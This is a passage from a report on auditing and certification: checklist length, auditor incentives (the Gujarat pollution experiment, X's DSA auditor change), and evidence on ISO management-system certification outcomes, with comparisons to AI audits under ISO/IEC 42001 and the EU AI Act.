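The number of failures was also in dispute. Officials counted 46 homes (1.6%) that failed at least one outcome in 2007–08, while Aged Care Crisis' *Aged Care in Australia 2007* put the number at 199. Some homes had improved since the 1980s, but Braithwaite and colleagues conclude that care had to be bad before assessors recorded a failure. Inspections became less demanding than under the earlier system, even though the list stayed short and broad.

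### Checklists for detecting fraud

Experiments with financial auditors can separate the effect of a checklist from the effect of a country or an inspection system. In these experiments, some auditors assess a company's risk of fraud with a list of warning signs, while others assess the same company without one.

Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* summarises an early checklist experiment that Pincus ran in 1989. The checklist made no significant difference when the case involved no fraud. When there was fraud, auditors with the checklist rated the risk lower, and so less accurately, than those without it.

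Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a fraud case that had led to action by the US financial regulator. Auditors with a standard risk checklist again rated the risk lower than those without one. Auditors given a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of procedures, designed less effective plans for finding the fraud, judged against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated. They were also no more willing to consult a fraud specialist.

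Wood tested a possible reason with 140 senior auditors from the largest accounting firms, who assessed a fictional college textbook publisher. Some received only relevant facts, while others also received irrelevant ones, such as how many paid holidays a company gives its staff. The irrelevant facts should not have affected the auditors' risk estimates, but auditors with a checklist lowered their estimates more in response to them than auditors without one did.

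Wood's explanation is that the checklist describes a typical fraudulent company. An auditor compares the client with that description and mistakes every feature that doesn't match for a sign of honesty. An auditor of AI systems could make a similar mistake with a list of known signs of bias. If a hiring tool showed none of these signs, the auditor might become more confident in it, even though its documentation mostly described features unrelated to bias.

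These experiments measured the auditors' accuracy, not whether they agreed with one another. A fraud checklist also differs from a standard because auditors use it to estimate one overall risk rather than to pass or fail the company on each item. The results are a warning about validity, because auditors who share a checklist may all become too optimistic in the same way, which would look like an improvement in a study that measured only agreement.

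### The Joint Commission's cut

The Joint Commission, the main private accreditor of American hospitals, has recently reversed the growth of its checklist. In June 2025, it announced it would remove 714 requirements from its hospital programme, according to the American Hospital Association's *Joint Commission streamlines accreditation process, removes over 700 requirements* (2025). It had already cut about 400 in 2023. Hall Render's *Accreditation Update Changes to the Joint Commission Standards* (2025) describes the new cut as a 50% reduction in the number of standards and says the programme introduces 14 national performance goals.

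The largest reductions came partly from merging related items. ASHE's *Joint Commission Standards Receive Significant Updates* gives the example of two chapters on buildings and fire safety, which together had 44 standards and 396 items. The Joint Commission combined them into one chapter and cut the items for ordinary hospitals by 48%, which still leaves roughly 200 items on the physical environment alone.

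The Joint Commission cut standards mainly to reduce the burden on hospitals. Its president said the new model "removes standards whose time has passed" (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission to cut more than 700 hospital standards in accreditation overhaul*). Consistency was at most a secondary reason for the cuts. A Joint Commission official told Becker's Hospital Review that many organisations had misread the standards because they were complex and repetitive (*Joint Commission's Accreditation 360 reimagines healthcare quality through clarity, data and collaboration*).

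The new programme took effect in January 2026. The Joint Commission could test whether the shorter list improves consistency by sending pairs of teams to a sample of hospitals, with one pair using the old list and another using the new one, and comparing how often the teams in each pair agree. Until someone does this, the cut shows that a large accreditor found its checklist too long, but not that its surveyors now agree more.

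### How long AI checklists are

The AI audits and methods already described have fewer items than American nursing-home inspections had, but most have more than the Australian system:

| Checklist | Items |
|---|---|
| Australian nursing-home standards, 1987 | 31 |
| Requirements for AI robustness audits, 2026 | 44 |
| Audit of X under the Digital Services Act | 75 |
| CEDAR-42001 questions for ISO/IEC 42001 | 159 |
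| US federal nursing-home standards, 1986 | More than 500 |

These counts depend on what the drafter treats as one item and what the list covers. Surve and colleagues, for example, took their questions only from Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001. Adding the controls in the standard's Annex A would have made the list longer.

A long checklist can still leave out most of what a buyer wants to know. In the trial on an invented robot company, 127 of the 159 items concerned how the company governed its AI, and only 32 concerned particular parts of the robots' operation, such as sensing, communication, control and human supervision. Splitting a management standard into more items produces more questions about management, so a longer list would still not be a test of the robots.

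ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, makes the most direct case for narrow items. Its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) calls for criteria that are "binary (compliant/non-compliant)", in the hope of creating the kind of public trust that financial audits provide. ForHumanity has separate catalogues of criteria for different laws and roles, and a company often needs several certificates at once. For example, ForHumanity requires a high-risk system that uses personal data to be certified for both the EU AI Act and data protection law, and some suppliers of AI components need their own certificates. The number of items therefore grows with the number of laws and suppliers involved.

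A yes-or-no question can also be as broad as the clause it replaces. ForHumanity uses the term "Relevant Legal Frameworks" so that the same criterion can apply in different countries. The term can include laws on equality, consumer protection, children and human rights. An auditor who ticks "compliant" for such an item has made many judgments, and another auditor can't see from the tick what they were. The same manual offers auditors help deciding whether compliance is sufficient, which they wouldn't need if the answers were obvious.

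The time available matters as much as the number of items. Australian teams spent an average of 6.5 hours in each home, or about 13 minutes per standard. At that pace, the 159 questions in CEDAR-42001 would take about 33 hours, which is feasible in a week-long audit. A list of 500 would take more than 100 hours. If a certification body adds items without adding days, its auditors are likely to tick items without reading them, as Braithwaite and Braithwaite saw in America.

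Software could solve part of this problem, because a language model can check a document against a thousand items without skipping any. It could also require an auditor to supply evidence before it accepts a "met". But auditors would still have to decide which of three overlapping items a fault belongs under, and providers could still write documents to match the items, much as nursing homes brought sleeping residents to activities.

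### Which Australian conditions an AI audit could meet

AI auditors could easily copy how Australian teams reached their ratings. For each broad requirement, they could write down the evidence for and against, look for gaps, agree on a rating and explain it to the provider, even when it is a pass. This would take time but no new technology, and would leave a record that another team could check.

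AI audits could also use a small number of broad requirements, as Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act already do with their seven main subjects. But the AIReg-Bench assessors applied five of those articles directly and reached an alpha of only 0.651, so a short list is not enough to make verdicts consistent. These assessors worked alone from documents about invented systems, whereas the Australian inspectors worked in teams, watched the home in operation and questioned its staff and residents.

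Shared understanding would be harder to achieve in AI auditing. The Australian inspectors applied standards that the industry had helped to write, and nearly every home's director had studied them. The harmonised standards for most of the AI Act are still drafts, and AI auditors may be lawyers, accountants or engineers. Training auditors and providers together on real cases would come closest to the Australian arrangement.

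The biggest difference is who can supply the answer. Two inspectors may disagree about what makes a room homelike, but both can ask residents whether the place feels like home. Similarly, an auditor of the ambulance software can ask dispatchers whether the ranking is easy to overrule. But the auditor can't learn how many strokes the software misses by asking callers, and most rejected job applicants don't know whether a hiring tool treated them fairly. Auditors have to measure these properties on a proper sample.

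Braithwaite and Braithwaite's objection to random sampling applies much less to AI audits. In American nursing homes, one inspector could spend most of a day choosing residents for the sample, and some inspectors secretly added people they had noticed on their tour. On one visit, four nurses debated for 37 minutes whether group therapy counted as physical therapy. Someone auditing an AI system can draw a thousand calls from a log in seconds and record exactly how they were chosen. The auditor should still be free to investigate a suspicious call outside the sample, as long as the report leaves that call out of the estimated error rate.

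For the ambulance software, a sensible checklist might therefore combine a few broad questions, such as whether dispatchers can use it safely, with precise tests for missed emergencies and false alarms. Splitting "valid" into 100 questions about documents would probably make the individual answers more consistent, but two auditors could agree on all 100 without testing the software on any calls.

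## Who pays the auditor, and how that affects the verdict

Organisations that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate choose and pay their certification body, and online platforms choose and pay their auditors under the Digital Services Act. A strict auditor therefore risks losing a client, and a clause that states an outcome but no method makes it easier for the auditor to avoid that risk by being lenient.

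Suppose a factory may release at most 150 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of air. An auditor who measures 200 and wants to please the factory's owner has to report a false figure, which anyone who repeats the measurement may expose. But an auditor who wants to please the maker of the ambulance software only has to agree that flagging 88% of life-threatening calls is "appropriate". The report then contains no false statement, so a second auditor could disagree with the verdict but couldn't prove that the first had done anything wrong.

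A provider can take advantage of this room for judgment even if every auditor is honest, because honest auditors differ in strictness. Suppose 40% of qualified auditors would pass a particular system. If the provider talks to three picked at random before hiring one, it has a 78% chance of finding at least one who would pass the system. It only needs to find out how each auditor reads the standard. Shopping around is much less useful when the requirement is a measured limit, since auditors who measure properly should get similar results.

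In the study of factory audits described earlier, auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when its customer did. The researchers only observed who paid, so the two groups of suppliers may have differed in other ways, which an experiment can rule out.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who reported on their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system. Each plant in the treatment group was assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other people repeated some of the auditors' measurements. The remaining plants kept the old system.

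Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Careless measurement can't easily explain this, because random errors would have produced readings on both sides of the limit.

In the treatment group, auditors reported more truthfully, and the share of plants they falsely reported as compliant fell sharply. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because a false pass had become harder to get. The cut in pollution matters more, since a truthful report does little for the neighbours if the plant keeps polluting.

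Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. An official who copied only the central pool might get a smaller effect, or none.

### What follows for clauses without a number

The Gujarat auditors misreported compliance with a numerical limit, even though a second measurement could have exposed them. An auditor who applies a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" runs less risk of exposure, and someone who would never invent a reading may still give a valued client the benefit of the doubt. Leniency could therefore be at least as common under open clauses. How common it is in AI audits will also depend on how hard auditors compete for clients and how closely they are supervised, and Gujarat is a poor guide to either.

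Assigning auditors and paying them centrally should work however the requirement is worded, because these changes act on the auditor's incentives. Repeat measurements can reveal a biased auditor only if someone has first set the criterion and the decision rule. If two auditors both find that the ambulance software flags 88% of life-threatening calls, and only one considers this appropriate, the repeat audit shows that they disagree but not that either is biased. If the requirement is instead to flag 90% of life-threatening calls, measured on calls like those the service receives, a second team can test the software on new calls and check the first team's figure.

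With enough audits, a regulator could detect leniency even under an open clause. It could randomly split providers into two equal groups, let those in the first choose their auditors, and assign auditors to those in the second. If 90% of the first group passed and only 70% of the second, choosing the auditor would almost certainly be affecting verdicts, although nobody could say which verdicts were wrong.

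### How certifiers defend the system

Dogui, Boiral and Heras-Saizarbitoria (2014), in *Audit fees and auditor independence*, interviewed 36 people in Canada who worked with ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management systems: 15 auditors, six managers of certification bodies, three inspectors from the national accreditation body, nine consultants and three environmental managers at certified companies. ISO 14001 is a close comparison for ISO/IEC 42001 because both are used to certify management systems, and certifiers of both follow ISO/IEC 17021, which describes payment by the client as "a potential threat to impartiality".

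About three-quarters of those interviewed considered it normal for the client to pay. About 55% thought it did no harm to independence, including all 15 auditors. They defended the system on several grounds:

- The client pays the certification body, and the auditor takes no part in negotiating the price.
- The fee is for the audit, so the client owes it whether or not it gets the certificate.
- Many clients want a thorough audit because it helps them improve.
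- The accreditation body inspects certifiers, and auditors who break the ethical rules can lose their jobs.

These points are reasonable, and the first two remove the crudest kind of pressure. But a certificate lasts three years, and then the client decides whether to renew the contract, so the fee for the next audit depends on the result of this one even if the current fee doesn't. And while some clients want a thorough audit, a company that only wants a certificate for its website will look for a certifier who asks fewer questions.

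About a quarter of interviewees thought that being paid by the client could threaten an auditor's independence, though they gave few actual examples. One freelance auditor guessed that certifiers stretched the limits of what was acceptable in about 30% of cases.

Two-thirds of the auditors who discussed adapting to clients said that their rigour depended partly on the client's size and resources, with small companies getting easier audits. The researchers had not expected this, since earlier work on financial auditing had suggested that rich clients would get easier audits. One auditor might set a higher performance threshold for a large company than for a small one. Others audited small companies faster because these could not always afford an in-depth audit. One compared this to treating a hospital patient "as his case requires".

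This is partly reasonable, because a firm with ten employees doesn't need a multinational's procedures. But Dogui and colleagues point out that a small company may pollute more than a large one, and a customer can't tell from the certificate how thoroughly the auditor checked. The same applies to AI, where a start-up with ten employees can sell a hiring tool that ranks a million applicants.

*Indépendance des auditeurs et enjeux éthiques de la certification* (Dogui, 2013), the thesis from which the paper comes, includes a related study of how people in the trade keep their confidence in auditors' independence. They relied on procedures, on stories and stereotypes, and on distancing themselves from the problem. For example, in the interviews about fees, interviewees mostly described conflicts of interest as something that had happened in financial auditing. The researchers suspect that some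 auditors had persuaded themselves that no conflict existed. Such auditors would sincerely deny being influenced, so the unanimous view of the 15 auditors is weak evidence either way.

Everyone interviewed was involved in certification, most earned money from it, and many had been recommended by other participants. The interviews are therefore a poor guide to how often auditors are lenient, but they are more useful for showing how leniency can happen without anyone feeling dishonest.

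### X changes its auditor

X's first auditor under the Digital Services Act, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. According to DSA Observatory, X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might reach a different view. X then hired BDO. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

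BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission is investigating. BDO did so. The table compares BDO's conclusions with those in FTI's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*.

| Duty | FTI, 2023–24 | BDO, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on content moderation, Article 15(1) | Negative | Positive |
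| Report on disputes and suspensions, Article 24(1) | Negative | Positive |
| Avoid deceptive design, Article 25(1) | Negative | No conclusion |
| Explain recommendations, Article 27(2) | Negative | Positive |
| Protect minors, Article 28(1) | Negative | Positive |
| Consider what influences systemic risks, Article 34(2) | Negative | No conclusion |
| Keep risk-assessment documents, Article 34(3) | No conclusion | Positive |
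| Reduce systemic risks, Article 35(1) | Negative | No conclusion |
| Keep a public archive of advertisements, Article 39 | Positive, partly with comments | No conclusion |
| Give researchers access to public data, Article 40(12) | Positive | No conclusion |

None of the seven negative conclusions in the table remained after the change of auditor. X may have fixed some of the problems. FTI found that X's transparency report left out figures on disputes and didn't separate different kinds of suspension, and a year later BDO found this information in the report. X could have added it quite easily, and anyone can check whether it did. FTI also found no accuracy figures for individual languages, while BDO found them for every official EU language.

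Improvement by X explains less of the change in verdict on protecting minors, because the two firms looked for different things. The Act requires "appropriate and proportionate measures". FTI failed X because it relied on the ages users entered and had no strong way to verify them. BDO later passed X after checking that it removed users under 13 and restricted the advertising shown to those under 18, but described no test of whether users had given their true age. Either reading of the Act is possible, though the one that X passed under is easier to meet. FTI may have asked for too much, since the Act doesn't oblige platforms to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor.

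BDO's interpretation was even easier to satisfy for Article 14(4), which requires a platform to enforce its rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". BDO defined this as "performed in accordance with X's policies" and gave a positive conclusion after making enquiries and inspecting the policies. FTI had also passed X, but commented that X seemed to treat verified accounts and accounts with many followers differently from ordinary ones. Under BDO's definition, that would be a fault only if X's policies prohibited it.

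One of BDO's positive conclusions is hard to follow. Platforms must keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years, and BDO reported that X had done so. But X has been subject to these rules only since 2023, so BDO could have confirmed at most that X planned to keep them that long.

FTI wasn't always the stricter judge. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that the Commission fined X in December 2025 for the deceptive design of its blue tick, the lack of transparency in its advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to public data. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* matches these findings to Articles 25, 39 and 40(12). FTI had given a negative opinion only on the first, and for a different reason: X had no established process for spotting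 manipulative design. It had found the advertising archive impractical to search but still considered it compliant. BDO gave no conclusion on any of the three.

The firms also used different standards and had different expertise. FTI used standards for auditors of information systems, and its team included former regulators and a machine-learning expert. BDO used the accountants' standard, ISAE 3000, with a team of accountants and information-systems auditors, some of whom knew data science. They might well have disagreed if both had audited X in the same year.

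X paid both firms, so payment by the client doesn't guarantee a lenient audit. BDO's missing conclusions don't show that it favoured X either, because other members of the industry group treated their clients the same way. DSA Observatory suspects that X chose BDO because it could expect BDO to leave those conclusions out. X's reasons aren't public and could have included price. But anyone who had read the group's guidance could have predicted that BDO would give no opinion on the main risk duties, so X could get that result by choosing BDO, without pressuring it.

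### Remedies

The Gujarat experiment supports only the first three remedies in the table, and only as a package. The Digital Services Act appears here because it covers recommender systems and ChatGPT.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Rules for AI that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditor | Gujarat | AI Act, for biometric systems meant for certain public authorities |
| Fixed pay from a central pool | Gujarat | None of those described so far |
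| Repeat audit | Gujarat | None of those described so far, as a routine check on auditors |
| Rotation | Factory audits, where returning teams reported fewer violations | Digital Services Act, after ten years |
| Published report | The cases of X and New York | Digital Services Act; New York's hiring law (summary only) |
| Accreditation or designation | Interviews with certifiers | AI Act's notified bodies; accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers |

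People in the trade trust accreditation more than any other remedy, and it can remove certifiers who are incompetent or openly corrupt. It is less suited to catching an auditor who always picks the most lenient defensible reading of a standard, because each file will look fine. Accreditors can have the same conflict of interest. One of the Canadian inspectors called it "a dilemma" that the accreditation body earns its money from the certifiers it judges.

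Outsiders could compare FTI's report with BDO's only because both were published. If an ISO/IEC 42001 client switched certifiers after a critical audit, its customers would see only the new certificate. But publication didn't make X follow FTI's advice, and the public version of BDO's report leaves out the names of many of the documents it inspected, so readers can't identify all the evidence behind its verdict.

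Rotation is meant to stop auditors from growing too close to a client. Dogui found no formal rules on it for ISO 14001, so clients got their way, and proposed changing auditors after six years, or two certification cycles. Interviewees objected that an auditor needs time to understand a client's system, and this is probably even more true for AI. A bigger weakness is that rotation still lets the client choose the next auditor. X's move from FTI to BDO, for example, would have satisfied any rotation rule.

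Assigning auditors takes away the provider's power to choose who judges its system. Under the AI Act, a provider that needs a notified body can normally choose any of them. But if a biometric system is meant for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, so the provider has no choice. For other systems, a public body could pick an assessor at random from those qualified for that type of AI. Limiting the draw to qualified assessors would answer the objection that a central office might send someone who doesn't understand the client's business.

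Only three of the 36 people in the Canadian interviews suggested an intermediary to pay or choose the certifiers, and none of the three was an auditor. Most of the others expected more bureaucracy, poorer communication and a false sense of security, and one manager at a certification body thought costs would rise tenfold. That seems far too high, because the intermediary would pay for the same audits and add only its own administration. The worry about false security is more reasonable, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee has little reason to work hard, even with no reason to flatter the client. This is why the repeat measurements in Gujarat mattered.

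Repeat audits needn't be expensive if they cover only a sample. At the earlier estimate of €7,500 per assessment, auditing one system in ten a second time would add an average of €750 per system. In New York, where the city had published a formula, state reviewers found many potential problems that the city's own agency had missed. Where a standard requires only "appropriate accuracy", a second auditor would first need to know what figure the first auditor had accepted, and why.

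## Whether certified organisations perform better

Even a strict, independent auditor can certify only what the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 covers procedures, but customers usually care about results. The standard dates only from 2023, so the evidence on results comes from older management-system standards: ISO 14001 for the environment, ISO 9001 for quality and OHSAS 18001 (since replaced by ISO 45001) for safety at work. None of these sets a minimum level of performance.

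### Selection, improvement and signal

Suppose certified factories have fewer injuries than others. Safe factories may have been more likely to apply for a certificate (a selection effect), or factories may have become safer by adopting the procedures in the standard (improvement). A buyer choosing a supplier may not mind which is true, because the certificate indicates a safer factory either way. But a manager deciding whether to pay for certification, or a government deciding whether to require it, needs to know whether adopting the procedures makes factories safer.

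The invented figures below are injuries per 100 workers per year.

| | Two years before certification | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that became certified | 5.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Factories that never did | 6.5 | 6.0 | −0.5 |

The gap in injuries between factories with and without a certificate was 1.5 before certification and 2.0 afterwards. Injuries fell by 1.0 at the certified factories, but they also fell by 0.5 at the others, perhaps because machines were getting safer everywhere. Subtracting one fall from the other leaves an improvement of 0.5, a quarter of the final gap. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. Looking only at the later figures, or only at the certified factories, could lead someone to credit certification with too much.

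The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without certification. If a new manager applied for the certificate and also replaced the most dangerous machines, the estimated benefit of certification would wrongly include the effect of the new machines. The estimate can also be too low, because a factory may make its main improvements while preparing for the audit, before the date on the certificate.

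Certification can be a true sign of better average performance and still mislead a buyer about a particular supplier. If factories in both groups vary around their averages of 4.0 and 6.0 with a standard deviation of 2, a buyer who chooses a random certified factory over a random uncertified one will get the more dangerous of the two about 24% of the time.

The economist Michael Spence showed that employers can learn from a college diploma that someone is productive even if college taught that person nothing, as long as less productive people find a diploma too difficult or expensive to be worth getting. *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (King, Lenox and Terlaak, 2005) applies this argument to ISO 14001. The certificate will identify clean factories if they can get certified more cheaply than dirty ones and buyers pay enough extra to cover the cost for the clean ones only.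 It won't identify them if any factory can pass by fixing its paperwork.

### Injuries at certified workplaces

The best American evidence on safety comes from *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024). The researchers combined records from some of the largest certification bodies, covering 1995 to 2016, with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The study included roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* (2022). The researchers matched each one with a similar uncertified workplace and compared the two groups' injury trends over several years before and after certification.

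Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022) reports that certified workplaces were safer to begin with and improved further after certification. Each additional injury or illness case was associated with a 21% lower probability of adopting a safety management system in the next two years. After certification, cases fell by an estimated 20% relative to matched workplaces, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties fell by 24%.

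A larger study in Denmark suggests the evidence is less conclusive than Bureau Veritas, which sells such certificates, claims when it writes that the research "eliminates all doubt". *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) used a national register of reportable accidents to compare 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 matched ones from 2010 to 2018. The table shows the rate of severe accidents at certified workplaces divided by the rate at the matched ones.

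| | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before certification | 0.86 | 0.76 to 0.98 |
| Three years after certification | 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.97 |

Certified workplaces had about 14% fewer severe accidents than other workplaces, so certification did indicate a safer workplace. But nearly all of this difference existed before they were certified, and their rate of all reportable accidents did not fall relative to the other workplaces in the three years after certification.

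Chance doesn't easily explain the disagreement between the two countries. A further 20% fall in Denmark would have lowered the ratio from 0.86 to about 0.69, which is below the whole interval for the later period. Dyreborg and colleagues accept that workplaces may have improved while preparing for certification. But this would explain the gap only if the preparations took effect about two years before certification, so selection seems more likely to explain most of it.

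Certification may also add less in Denmark, where the law already requires every employer to assess its workplace risks in writing. Or certified American employers may have become less willing to record minor injuries, which would lower the reported figures because the Bureau of Labor Statistics relies on employers' own reports. But according to BSI, the estimated fall was similar for cases of different severity, and serious injuries are harder to hide.

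Other evidence is divided too. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock markets and found gains in safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability. The gains were larger where operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one step quickly affects the next. At six companies in Iran, injury rates were no lower in certified years than in other years, and only one of the three certified companies became safer. Six companies are too few to contradict the US results, but they show that a company can be certified without becoming safer.

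### Pollution and breaches of the law

Research on ISO 14001 is further complicated because a factory can run an environmental management system without having it certified. King and colleagues distinguished having a system from having it certified, using data on 7,899 American factories from 1995 to 2001. Factories that produce toxic waste above certain levels must report each year how they have tried to reduce it and where the ideas came from. The researchers treated ideas from sources such as internal audits or a formal employee suggestion scheme as evidence of a working system.

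About 3,300 factories had reported such evidence before 1995, when ISO 14001 did not yet exist. Factories that later became certified were more likely than others to have a working system. This is modest support for the view that the certificate signals a working system, which is what the auditor is supposed to confirm.

Factories were also more likely to seek certification if their likely buyers were far away, and there was some evidence that foreign buyers had the same effect. This fits the idea that companies use certificates to reassure customers who can't easily check a factory for themselves. Factories were also more likely to seek certification if their parent company owned a potential buyer. The researchers had predicted this because they expected a supplier with a secure customer to have less reason to keep improving and to need more monitoring.

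One study measured pollution by comparing each factory's waste, weighted by toxicity, with the amount expected for its size and industry. Yin and Schmeidler (2008), in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, summarise the study as finding that certification added little beyond having a management system.

Comparing certified factories with all others measures the combined effect of the management system and the certificate, while comparing them only with factories that have uncertified systems measures what the certificate adds. Yin and Schmeidler sorted earlier studies this way. Two of the four studies that made the broader comparison found an improvement, as did two of the six that made the narrower one.

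*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, by Potoski and Prakash, reports one of the positive results, from a study of 3,709 American facilities subject to clean-air law. Only 151 of them had ISO 14001 certificates by the end of 2001. On average, regulators listed a facility as in breach of the rules in 11.4% of the months in 2000 and 2001. Certification reduced this share by an estimated 7.7 percentage points, or about 1.8 months out of 24. The estimate is imprecise because so few facilities were certified, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 3.4 months.

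Selection seems to have worked differently here than for safety. Facilities that polluted more and received more inspections were more likely to seek certification. So were those that had been in breach some of the time, rather than always or never. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified facilities could therefore have made certification look less useful than it was.

Potoski and Prakash dealt with this by estimating how likely each facility was to certify and using that estimate to adjust the comparison. They assumed that a facility's emissions affected its legal compliance only by influencing its decision to certify. They defend this assumption by arguing that clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and record-keeping rather than limit how much a facility can pollute, and they report that the result didn't depend on it.

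A harder problem is that regulators may have known which facilities had certificates when they decided which were in breach. The nine regulators interviewed for the study all saw ISO 14001 as a sign of some commitment to the environment. One said that very few regulators would give a certified facility an automatic pass. Even so, a little extra patience could produce part of the effect.

Emissions data depend less on a regulator's opinion of a facility. In *Covenants with weak swords*, an analysis of more than 3,000 facilities under the same law, certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. In *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019) studied American makers of transport equipment and allowed the effect of certification to differ between heavy and light polluters. They found that certification reduced on-site toxic releases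 only among the top 10% of polluters. It did not reduce off-site releases. A buyer who looked only at on-site releases could easily overestimate the overall environmental benefit.

### Managers' opinions and outside records

Most research on ISO 14001 relies on what managers think. *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 94 papers, chosen from 2,796 for their relevance and rigour. Of these, 81% measured environmental impact by people's perceptions, and only 14% used databases such as government pollution records. Among the papers that identified their respondents, about three-quarters had questioned environmental managers or specialists, who often run the certified system themselves. Only 17% of the 94 papers dealt with the risk of flattering answers.

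The table shows how many papers covered each outcome and what share found a significant benefit.

| Outcome | Papers | Found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with regulations | 14 | 100% |
| Rigour and effectiveness of environmental practices | 20 | 95% |
| Use of energy and resources | 13 | 92% |
| Image and relations with stakeholders | 22 | 91% |
| Waste | 19 | 84% |
| Air pollution | 16 | 63% |
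| Water contamination | 6 | 33% |

Nearly every paper in the review found that certification made a company's practices more rigorous, but rigour is largely a matter of opinion. The papers agreed much less about whether certification reduced air and water pollution, which governments often record. This suggests that relying on managers' opinions overstates the benefits of certification. But the review doesn't separate the results for each outcome by type of data, so the difference could also be because certification improves practices more than it reduces pollution.

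Counting papers also doesn't show how large an effect is, because a 1% cut in waste counts the same as a 50% cut. Journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect, and only 7% of the papers followed organisations over time. A few studies with good records and a comparison group are therefore better evidence for a buyer than the overall count.

### Certificates without changes in practice

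Researchers use the term decoupling when an organisation holds a certificate but doesn't follow the certified procedures in its daily practice. For example, a certified factory may have a rule that someone must check its chemical drums for leaks every week. If nobody checks the drums but the foreman still signs the form each Friday, the auditor will find a complete set of forms.

Decoupling is tempting when a customer demands a certificate but never visits. ISO 14001 also gives companies much freedom in how they apply it. Yin and Schmeidler describe earlier research on ISO 9000, the family of quality standards that includes ISO 9001, which divided organisations into three groups. "Ceremonial integrators" changed as little as possible, "quality enthusiasts" believed in the standard and followed it, and dissenters thought adopting it had been a mistake and resisted.

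It is hard to say how common decoupling is. Boiral and colleagues found reports of superficial adoption in 11 of their 94 papers, but this doesn't show how often it happens, because most of the papers concentrated on benefits. In a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, a small group of certified workplaces reported plenty of systematic safety procedures but few specific measures to prevent harm (Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues, 2022, *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*). The true number could be higher, because the workplaces described their own efforts, and one that was deliberately faking them would have had little reason to admit it.

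The effect of decoupling on results is a little clearer. Yin and Schmeidler analysed a survey sent to every American facility with an ISO 14001 certificate. Facilities that had built the standard into their daily work were more likely to report environmental improvement and to credit certification for it. The same was true of facilities that had added performance goals and tracked their progress, which ISO 14001 leaves to each facility's discretion. However, the facilities reported their own efforts and results, and a manager proud of the system may exaggerate both.

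Aravind and Christmann addressed this weakness in 2011 by looking at both environmental performance and quality of implementation. They found that certified American facilities that implemented ISO 14001 well performed better than those that implemented it poorly. Boiral and colleagues list Aravind and Christmann's paper among six that found no significant link between certification and air pollution. The two results are compatible. If half of certified factories cut their emissions by 20% and the other half change nothing, the average cut is only 10%, which could easily go undetected in a study of a few hundred factories.

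Reviews of the research identify conditions under which certification works better. Boiral and colleagues found that support from managers was the condition mentioned most often, in 17 papers. Most of the papers that examined the age of certificates found that the standard worked better in companies that had been certified for longer. For workplace safety, *Making occupational health and safety management systems 'work'* (2020) concludes that success depends on particular combinations of circumstances within the organisation. But managers who care about safety might have reduced accidents without any certificate, so some of these conditions may just reflect selection again.

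A company can also follow all its procedures and still miss important problems. In *Making work environment auditable*, Hohnen and Hasle studied certified safety systems in Denmark that complied with the standard but still had difficulty with complex problems at work. Certification also changed which topics the systems dealt with. An auditor can check for a missing machine guard much more easily than for stress from overwork, so a company preparing for an audit has a reason to focus on the guard.

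### Sales and survival under ISO 9001

ISO 9001 is meant to improve quality, but the best-known comparisons measure business success. In a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, those that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment, total payroll and average earnings grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not.

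Companies listed on American stock markets show a similar pattern. Three years after certification to an ISO 9000 standard, they performed better financially than every comparison group the researchers tried. The size of the advantage depended on how the researchers chose the group, for instance whether they matched companies by size, past performance or both.

Neither comparison shows that certified companies made better products. A certified company's sales may rise simply because some customers buy only from certified suppliers, even if its products have as many defects as before. The survival result could also partly reflect which companies seek certification, because managers who expect to close a company within two years are unlikely to pay for a certificate. Matching companies by size and industry can't account for these private expectations.

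### Hospital accreditation and deaths

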